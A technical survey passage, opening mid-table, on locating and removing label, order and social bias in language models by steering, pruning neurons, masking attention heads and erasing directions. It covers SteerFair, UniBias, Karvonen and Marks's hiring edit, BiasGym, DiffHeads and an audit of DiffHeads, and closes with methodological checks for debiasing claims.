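| LLaVA (13B) | 71.0% | 71.5% | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| IDEFICS (9B) | 52.6% | 52.1% | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| InstructBLIP (13B) | 51.4% | 50.3% | 24.2 | 0.6 |

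LLaVA's result is a real improvement because the model became less sensitive to order without losing accuracy. InstructBLIP's apparently better result means little, since a model that answers "yes" to every question would also score about 50% in both orders. On multiple-choice science questions, SteerFair more than halved InstructBLIP's spread, from 21.3 to 9.2 points, and slightly raised its accuracy, but IDEFICS's spread fell only from 18.1 to 15.2 points.

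Directions from one dataset sometimes worked on another. A direction from a general image benchmark reduced LLaVA's spread on the relation questions to 1.5 points and raised its accuracy to 73.2%. But a direction from the relation questions lowered InstructBLIP's score on the general benchmark from 1,176 to 844. Adila and colleagues compared SteerFair with a steering method that uses labelled data, but not with calibration or steering along random directions.

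### Pruning neurons and heads that copy

Some tasks have no fixed list of labels to calibrate. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, studied one such task, counting the vowels in a word. If the demonstrations are "banana -> 3" and "plum -> 1" and the query is "education", the right answer is 5. A model that answers "3" has made a copying error, which they define as a wrong answer that appears among the demonstrated answers.

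The researchers collected these copying errors and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to them. This method raises a neuron's value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and adds up the effect on the gap between the probabilities of the copied and right answers. They then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They used validation on other vowel-counting prompts to choose which layer to prune and what share of its neurons to remove, from 1% to 10%.

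The pruned neurons stayed the same for all later tasks, which included forming plurals, naming capitals, classifying sentiment and counting objects. Ali and colleagues report improvements in models including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. Before pruning, most of the errors that three small models made on three of the word tasks were copying errors.

Their definition is less useful for classification. If the prompt shows every label, every wrong answer counts as a copying error, even when copying didn't cause it. An improvement in sentiment classification therefore doesn't show that the pruned neurons copied labels. The definition is more informative for open-ended answers, because a model can be wrong in many ways without repeating a demonstration.

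Other work attributes the bias to attention heads. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt gave models demonstrations with systematically wrong labels and found "false induction heads" in late layers, which attend to these labels and copy them. They reported that removing these heads reduced the damage. Liu notes that the effect weakened when the labels were "A" and "B", and argues that copying one misleading label can't explain the results with five different nonsense labels, where the models spread their answers over the whole set. A general tendency to copy from label positions could still produce that pattern, but then the heads to remove would be the ones that in-context learning depends on.

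### Why removing heads can fail

Liu tried to reduce fixation by setting heads to zero, but this failed. The experiment is a fairly direct test of the idea behind UniBias, because Liu ranked the heads by their direct contribution to the demonstrated label, much as UniBias scores heads with the logit lens.

Replacing the outputs of attention heads with those from a balanced prompt worked. Replacing one head's output recovered 17% of the gap between the original and balanced prompts, and replacing eight recovered 130%, which overshoots the balanced result. The method is useful for locating the bias but not for repairing it, because it needs a balanced prompt for every query, and that prompt could be used directly instead.

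UniBias may have succeeded where Liu's ablation failed because it was tested on a milder bias. Its main tests used one demonstration of each label, so the bias may have come from a few components, whereas with eight identical labels, many heads push towards the same answer. UniBias also searches over sets of components, while Liu removed a small group chosen in advance.

Strengthening useful heads also has limits. Gao and Gao doubled the output of three readers in Qwen3-4B, which raised the right label's margin by 0.25 to 0.40 nats, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for three random heads. Multiplying the output by eight lowered the margin by 0.56 to 0.84 nats. The three amplified readers also could not replace the other seventeen in the group, so we can't assume the rest are redundant when correcting only a few strong heads. Since readers tend to favour recent labels, amplifying them could also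 strengthen recency bias.

UniBias could also remove a head that corrects a bias, such as one of the brake heads, which push the prediction away from the most recent label. If the demonstrations stay the same, the last label does too, so a brake head consistently favours the other label and can meet the bias and low-variance criteria. The relatedness criterion would prevent the removal of a brake head that only lowers the last label's score, because that head's label scores would add up to a negative number. A brake head that mainly raises the other label's score could still be removed.

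The grid search gives some protection because it checks the balance of the whole model. Suppose some heads add 1.0 nats to the last label and others, the brakes, subtract 0.9. Masking only the brakes would increase the lean toward that label from 0.1 to 1.0 nats, so the search would reject that choice. Masking a standard list of heads on new prompts without rechecking the balance takes the least work, but it loses this protection and is the most likely to remove a useful correction unnoticed.

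### Comparisons on newer models

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares UniBias with two output corrections, PriDe and CalibraEval, on newer models. PriDe estimates a model's preference for certain option letters and removes it from the probabilities. CalibraEval learns to adjust the probabilities so that judgements agree when two options swap places. The paper studies bias from the order and letters of the answer options, so its results apply only indirectly to bias from demonstrations.

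The table gives averages over the paper's seven benchmarks. Consistency measures how often a model chooses the same answer when the options change places. The average for consistency is rough because the paper defines it differently for two and four options.

| Model | Measure | Uncorrected | UniBias | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 52.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% | 57.3% |
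| | Consistency | 43.6% | 62.1% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | 66.7% | 65.3% | 68.7% | 66.6% |
| | Consistency | 66.9% | 58.5% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Accuracy | 73.7% | 75.4% | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| | Consistency | 79.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% | 80.9% |

UniBias did best in Llama, was about level with PriDe in the largest model, and made Qwen3-8B less consistent than it was without correction. The averages include failures even in Llama. On JudgeBench, a test with two options, UniBias raised Llama's accuracy from 35% to 50%. But Llama's consistency was only 23%, so on most pairs it apparently chose the same position whichever answer was there.

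Later methods continue both lines of work. Zheng and colleagues describe BNP (2025), which prunes parameters linked to option bias, and PINE and RoToR, which change attention masks or position numbers to weaken the influence of order. Their own method trains the model to give the same answer in every order. It raised Llama's average consistency to 74.9% when the model answered directly, compared with 62.1% for UniBias. Unlike masking, it requires fine-tuning, but it doesn't require identifying the components that cause the bias.

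On present evidence, changing components works better than calibration that relies on artificial text, but it has not been shown to work better than an output correction with equally good data. For a standard classification task, RBCorr or batch calibration is the better first choice because it is simpler and can't damage the model's other abilities. Masking is worth trying if the margins no longer rank the queries well, since no constant correction can fix the ranking. Pruning has a clearer purpose in open-ended tasks such as vowel counting, which have no fixed label scores to correct.

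## Can social bias be removed by changing internal components?

Researchers who edit a model's internals to reduce social bias mostly test on zero-shot prompts, so their findings apply only indirectly to prompts with demonstrations. An edit might stop the name "Susan" from activating a stereotype but still let the model learn from the demonstrations that past employers rejected the women. UniBias used demonstrations, but it targeted label bias rather than social bias. Zero-shot experiments can still show whether a component causes social bias and what else changes when researchers remove it.

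### Erasing race and gender from the residual stream

The strongest results come from simulated hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models which applicants to interview, using résumés that were identical except for names that signalled different races and genders. Every prompt told the model to avoid bias. With a simple task description, the racial gap in interview rates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models.

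The instruction stopped working once the prompt looked more like a real one. Adding a company's name, location and culture from a public careers page raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, and they persisted after Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases about diversity from one company's description. Asking the closed models to reason first removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

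Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models as follows:

1. Run the model on short synthetic texts about people of each group, and average the residual stream for each group at every layer.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and call the midpoint *b*.
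4. While the model reads a real prompt, move every residual-stream vector *v* to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Suppose the averages along *u* are 12 for men and 8 for women. The edit gives every applicant the midpoint, 10. Setting the value to 0 would also remove the difference, but later layers would then receive vectors unlike any they normally process. This may be why zeroing left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, while moving to the midpoint did not.

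After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from synthetic texts but also worked on real résumés, and on résumés without names that mentioned either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the average interview rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not equalise the groups by rejecting everyone. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

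The main results compare each edited model only with the original. A comparison with models edited along random directions would be useful, but arbitrary damage seems unlikely to close the gap in four models and leave most of their exam scores nearly unchanged.

This edit could also reduce bias that the model picks up from demonstrations. It acts at every position in the prompt, so it would remove much of the information about gender from both the demonstrations and the query. A model that can't identify which past applicants were women would have trouble learning that women get the label "no". Karvonen and Marks did not test this, and a model may also encode gender in ways that a single direction per layer does not capture.

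### Removing stereotypes but keeping the knowledge

Erasing gender everywhere removes information that some tasks need, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B without harming its ability to recognise groups. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to respond to a recognisable pattern in the text.

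The model had to label lists of eight words. For names, such as "Lakshmanan" or "Javon", there is a right answer. For occupations, such as "nurse" or "sheriff", there is no right gender or race, so an unbiased model should use the labels equally often. Shan and Mueller measured the skew as a KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)},$$

where *P*(*c*) is how often the model gives an occupation the label *c* and *R*(*c*) is how often it should. A value of 0 means the two match. For a third task, predicting the education level that goes with an occupation, *R* came from US labour statistics.

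They selected features either by attribution, taking those with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, or by correlation, taking those most active when a particular group is present. With each method, they removed the top 100 features per layer.

| Task used to select features | Skew measured | Before | After removal by attribution | After removal by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
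| Gender of names | Gender of occupations | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.656 |
| Race of names | Race of occupations | 0.910 | 0.599 | 1.125 |
| Education level of occupations | Education level of occupations | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 |

Attribution reduced the racial skew by about a third, while the model's accuracy at recognising race from names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. The gender skew fell by just 6%.

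For education, attribution raised the skew by 75%. The model began to answer "Bachelor" for most occupations. It gave this answer every time for teachers, whom it had previously assigned a master's degree a quarter of the time. This looks more like lost knowledge about jobs than a new prejudice. Removing the features behind the gender labels of occupations also raised the education skew, from 1.692 to 2.266, while cutting the gender skew by only 3.5%. Perplexity, used here to measure how irregular the output lists were as scored by another language model, rose by 70.5%.

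The effects of the edits also depended on the prompt's format. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, removing race features lowered its accuracy on names and increased the racial skew.

Shan and Mueller also tried the gender edit on WinoGender, a pronoun test with 720 sentences, 240 of which use a pronoun that goes against the occupation's usual gender. Removing attribution features raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. The published averages imply that accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82–83%, so the gain was limited to sentences where a stereotype misleads the model.

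It is less clear that the choice of features produced this gain. Removing only the features that both methods had selected gave 78.3%, and removing only the attribution features that correlation had not selected gave 78.9%, though the two sets have no features in common. Either both sets contain a good part of the stereotype, or removing many other sets of features would also have helped. Removing random features would test this.

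### Removing attention heads

Other researchers look for a small number of attention heads to switch off. Biased answers vary a lot, which makes the responsible heads hard to identify, so *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the bias first. It adds one new token to the vocabulary to stand for an invented country, and trains only that token's vector on 500 paragraphs that express a stereotype, such as that the country's people are always late. It then compares questions about the invented country with the same questions about real ones. It scores each head by how much the head directly favours the stereotyped answer over the other answer, and sets the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero.

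They tested the edited models on real countries and had another language model rate the stereotypes in the output from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). The edited models also received a prompt that told them to avoid the stereotype. The fair comparison is therefore with the same prompt and no edit:

| Model | No intervention | Prompt only | Prompt, and heads found with the invented country removed | Prompt, and heads found without it removed |
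|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.28 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Most of the improvement came from the prompt. Removing heads with the full method improved the score by a further 0.06 to 0.10 in four models, but in Gemma it cancelled the benefit of the prompt. Removing heads found without the invented country worked better in Gemma and Mistral and worse in the other three, so strengthening the bias first does not reliably help. On 66 sentences with stereotypes that were not used to choose the heads, the full method lowered the score from 0.18 with the prompt alone to 0.04 in Qwen, and from 0.17 to 0.07 in Llama 3.1. MMLU accuracy dropped by up to about 8 points, though usually by less than 3.

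Islam and colleagues cite *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) as earlier evidence that a small subset of a model's layers or directions carries demographic bias, and for the risk that editing these parts will harm other abilities.

Some of that harm comes from removing whole heads, which also have other functions. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compared this with a narrower edit on four small, older models, including BERT and GPT-2. The narrower edit removes only the four directions in which a head's output changes most when "he" becomes "she". Applied to 20 heads in GPT-2, it reduced the measured bias from 15.3 to 9.8 and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 71 to 76. Zeroing 20 whole heads reduced the bias to 10.5 and raised perplexity to 96.

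Jahan measures bias as the average difference in probability between "he" and "she" in the same sentence. That difference would also be large in a model that prefers "he" for both mechanics and nurses, even though this is not an occupational stereotype. Jahan also used the same sentences to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the result. On StereoSet, a separate test in which 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, BERT's score rose from 54.8 to 55.8 and GPT-2's from 60.2 to 61.7, both slightly further from 50.

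### DiffHeads

The most striking reductions in bias come from DiffHeads, a method introduced by Han, Song and colleagues (2025) in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*. They asked models questions such as who is more trustworthy, men or women. The models gave far more unfair answers when told to answer directly than when told to think step by step, and DiffHeads builds on this difference. Han and colleagues suggest that direct answers activate a few "bias heads" that stay mostly inactive during reasoning.

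To find them, they collect fair and unfair answers and give every head a score on each set:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[(W_h z_{r,h})^{\top}\,\bar{v}\Big]_+^2.$$

Here *R* is the set of tokens in the answer, *W_h z_{r,h}* is what head *h* adds to the residual stream at token *r*, and $\bar{v}$ is an average vector for the answer's opening tokens. The brackets turn negative values into zero. A head scores high if it pushes strongly towards the answer that the model gave. DiffHeads then switches off heads that rank high on unfair answers but not on fair ones. These are the shares of unfair answers to direct questions:

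| Model | Original | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.9% | 68.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.7% | 27.7% | 10.8% |

Llama's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.1% on a knowledge test and from 86.3% to 82.1% on school mathematics after the intervention, although Han and colleagues describe the effect on the models' other abilities as minimal. Their definition of fairness is also a concern, because another language model judged the answers and counted a refusal as fair and a choice of either group as unfair. Anything that makes a model less likely to choose a group would therefore improve its score.

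### What does a bias head's score measure?

Alam rebuilt DiffHeads on the same two models to find out what affects the scores, and confirmed the difference between the prompts. Among answers that could count as fair or unfair, Qwen chose a group in 80% of the direct answers and 22.5% of those with reasoning. The evidence that bias heads explain this difference was much weaker.

Alam first suspected that the bias scores reflected answer length, since choosing a group takes a few words and declining to choose takes many. Alam scored the heads again by comparing long answers with short ones, ignoring fairness. These scores correlated with the bias scores at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so the heads with high bias scores tended to be those less active in long answers. Four further checks also seemed to show that DiffHeads finds heads associated with short answers.

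An experiment then showed that this conclusion was wrong. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and asked the same 60 questions under four instructions, including "choose and explain in detail" and "answer in a single short sentence". The answers included long unfair ones and short fair ones, which the original data had lacked. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' scores.

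That figure alone is weak evidence, because answers of about ten tokens don't differ much in length. The other prompts provide better evidence. The score's correlation with length was −0.68 for direct answers and +0.22 for answers with reasoning, while its correlation with unfairness was positive under all four instructions. Scores were high for the shortest answers (10 tokens on average) and the longest (384), but low for those in between (165), a pattern that a head responding to length could not produce.

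The instruction explained 64% of the variation in scores. The four prompts differed in wording, instruction position and answer format, so the experiment can't show which of these matters. It does show that scores from different prompts are not comparable, yet DiffHeads selects its heads by pooling answers to two kinds of prompt.

### "Unfair" and "names a group"

The remaining correlation with unfairness doesn't clearly support DiffHeads, because "unfair" meant almost the same as "mentions a group". Under Alam's labelling rule, which follows the original definition closely, an answer is unfair if it picks one of the two groups, which in practice requires naming that group. A short refusal usually says that the trait doesn't depend on gender, without using the word "men" or "women". Among the one-sentence answers, "unfair" and "mentions a group" agreed in 59 of 60 cases.

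A head that helps to write the word "men" would therefore get the same high score as a head that carries a prejudice about men. Controlling for the word statistically doesn't help, because almost all unfair answers name a group and almost no fair ones do. The experiment would need a different kind of answer, such as a choice between "A", "B" and "neither can be inferred", with the groups and the refusal changing places between questions so that no single word is associated with unfairness.

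Tests that compare matched sentences also have this problem. If two sentences differ only in "he" and "she", a head that responds to the pronoun will respond differently to each sentence, whether or not it has anything to do with a stereotype.

### Does switching off the heads reduce unfairness?

Alam also switched off the selected heads and asked each model 80 new questions. Han and colleagues had not fully specified the vector $\bar{v}$, so Alam tried two interpretations of it, which selected largely different heads. In Qwen, the share of unfair answers rose by 1 percentage point under one interpretation and by 11 under the other. In Llama, it rose by 9 points under one and fell by 13 under the other.

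The one reduction was an artefact. In that run, 25 of Llama's 80 answers fitted neither category, and Alam excluded the result. Of the other 55 answers, 32 were unfair, which gives the rate of 58%. If the 25 had counted as "not unfair", the rate would have been 40% (32 of 80), and the edit would have looked like a large success.

Damaged text often looks fair in this way because it gives no clear answer. In an earlier test, switching off one random set of heads turned 19 unfair answers into fair ones, but 14 of the 19 contained faults such as doubled words. Excluding broken answers removes only part of the problem, because a model may break more often on questions where it would otherwise have chosen a group. The share of broken answers therefore has to appear next to the bias score. Alam points to a more extreme case in *Attention Pruning* (2026), where random pruning had the best bias score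 in its table row but raised perplexity to about a million times the original.

To check that the experiment could detect an effect, Alam also switched off heads that ranked high on refusals but not on unfair answers. This turned 8 refusals into choices in Qwen and 13 in Llama, and no choices into refusals. The set-up could therefore detect the influence of ten heads. More than 70% of answers were unfair to begin with, so there was also plenty of room for a reduction.

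The prompt mattered far more than any attention head. It included a role for Qwen to play, and removing that role lowered the share of unfair answers from 97% to 18%.

### How far does the audit reach?

Alam used 60 questions to select the heads, while Han and colleagues used 2,516, so a weak effect could have gone undetected in the smaller sample. Two halves of Alam's data gave nearly identical scores, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Both models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and nobody checked whether compression changes the scores. Rules, rather than a language model, labelled the answers. The labels matched a human reader's on 87% of a sample, but there was only one reader, and the rules were applied only to the first 250 characters of an answer.

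The original paper also doesn't state how many heads to select, and its selection equation contradicts its description. Alam's version could therefore differ from the one that produced the published reductions. The audit shows that the published description is not enough to reproduce the effect on these two models, and that the scores can't identify bias heads without a better experiment. It does not show that social bias has no location in the model. Its result also does not apply directly to the edit by Karvonen and Marks, who chose directions from labelled texts rather than from the model's own answers and measured decisions on matched résumés.

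### A necessary head may not carry the bias

Suppose that a better experiment did find heads whose removal reduces stereotyping. It would still be unclear what those heads do. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence about a head's role:

- Removing the head damages the behaviour.
- A simple classifier can read the relevant information from its output.
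- Restoring its normal output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Moving its output into a different prompt carries the behaviour along.

Quirke tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of correct answers to clock problems by 1.88 nats. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of that drop. By the usual standards, this head looks like part of the mechanism for adding times.

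Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. If the head stored the instruction to add, this should have shifted the model towards the addition answer. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.21 nats, but the corresponding rise was 1.34 nats in a control where both problems required the same operation. The head therefore carried general information about the other prompt rather than the operation.

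None of the heads in the full test passed all four criteria. The test covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task, and only selected heads rather than feed-forward layers or larger groups of components. The method succeeded with a known function vector, but only in a prompt that left the task open, so Quirke does not conclude that transferable heads are absent.

The tasks had no social content, but the distinction also applies to bias. A head that helps a model read names may be necessary for stereotyped answers without containing a stereotype. To test such a head, one could take its output from a prompt about Steven and insert it into a differently worded prompt about Susan. If the head carries the bias, Susan's margin should move towards Steven's, and a swap between Steven and David should have little effect.

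### Checks for a debiasing claim

A selected set of heads or features needs to be compared with several matched random sets, and the number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If the selected set were no better than random, it would still beat all the others in a comparison with ten random sets one time in eleven, or about 9% of the time. Bringing this chance below the usual 5% threshold takes at least 20 random sets.

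The measure used to evaluate debiasing should be independent of the one used to select the components. In an early example, according to Alam, *Bias A-head?* (2023) used the same test to choose heads and evaluate the results, then repeated the evaluation with a different test after noticing the overlap. DiffHeads uses the same definition of unfairness for selection and evaluation, so new questions alone would not make its evaluation independent. For decisions about people, the gap between groups on matched applications is a better second measure than another rating of stereotyped text.

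An edit also has to work on prompts unlike those used to develop it. Karvonen and Marks mention an earlier method by Nguyen and Tan (2025) that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but did poorly with new prompt templates. For in-context learning, the edit must be tested on new prompts with both gender-linked and experience-based demonstrations. If it closes the gap only on the experience-based ones, it has blocked bias that comes from stereotypes but not bias that comes from the demonstrations.

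Finally, the edited model must still do its job. Besides running general exams, the researcher should count broken answers and refusals on the bias test, and check that the model still prefers qualified applicants to unqualified ones. Some tasks also depend on the information that the edit removes. A model that can no longer tell whether a person is male or female might be acceptable for screening job applications, but not for a diagnosis in which the patient's sex matters.
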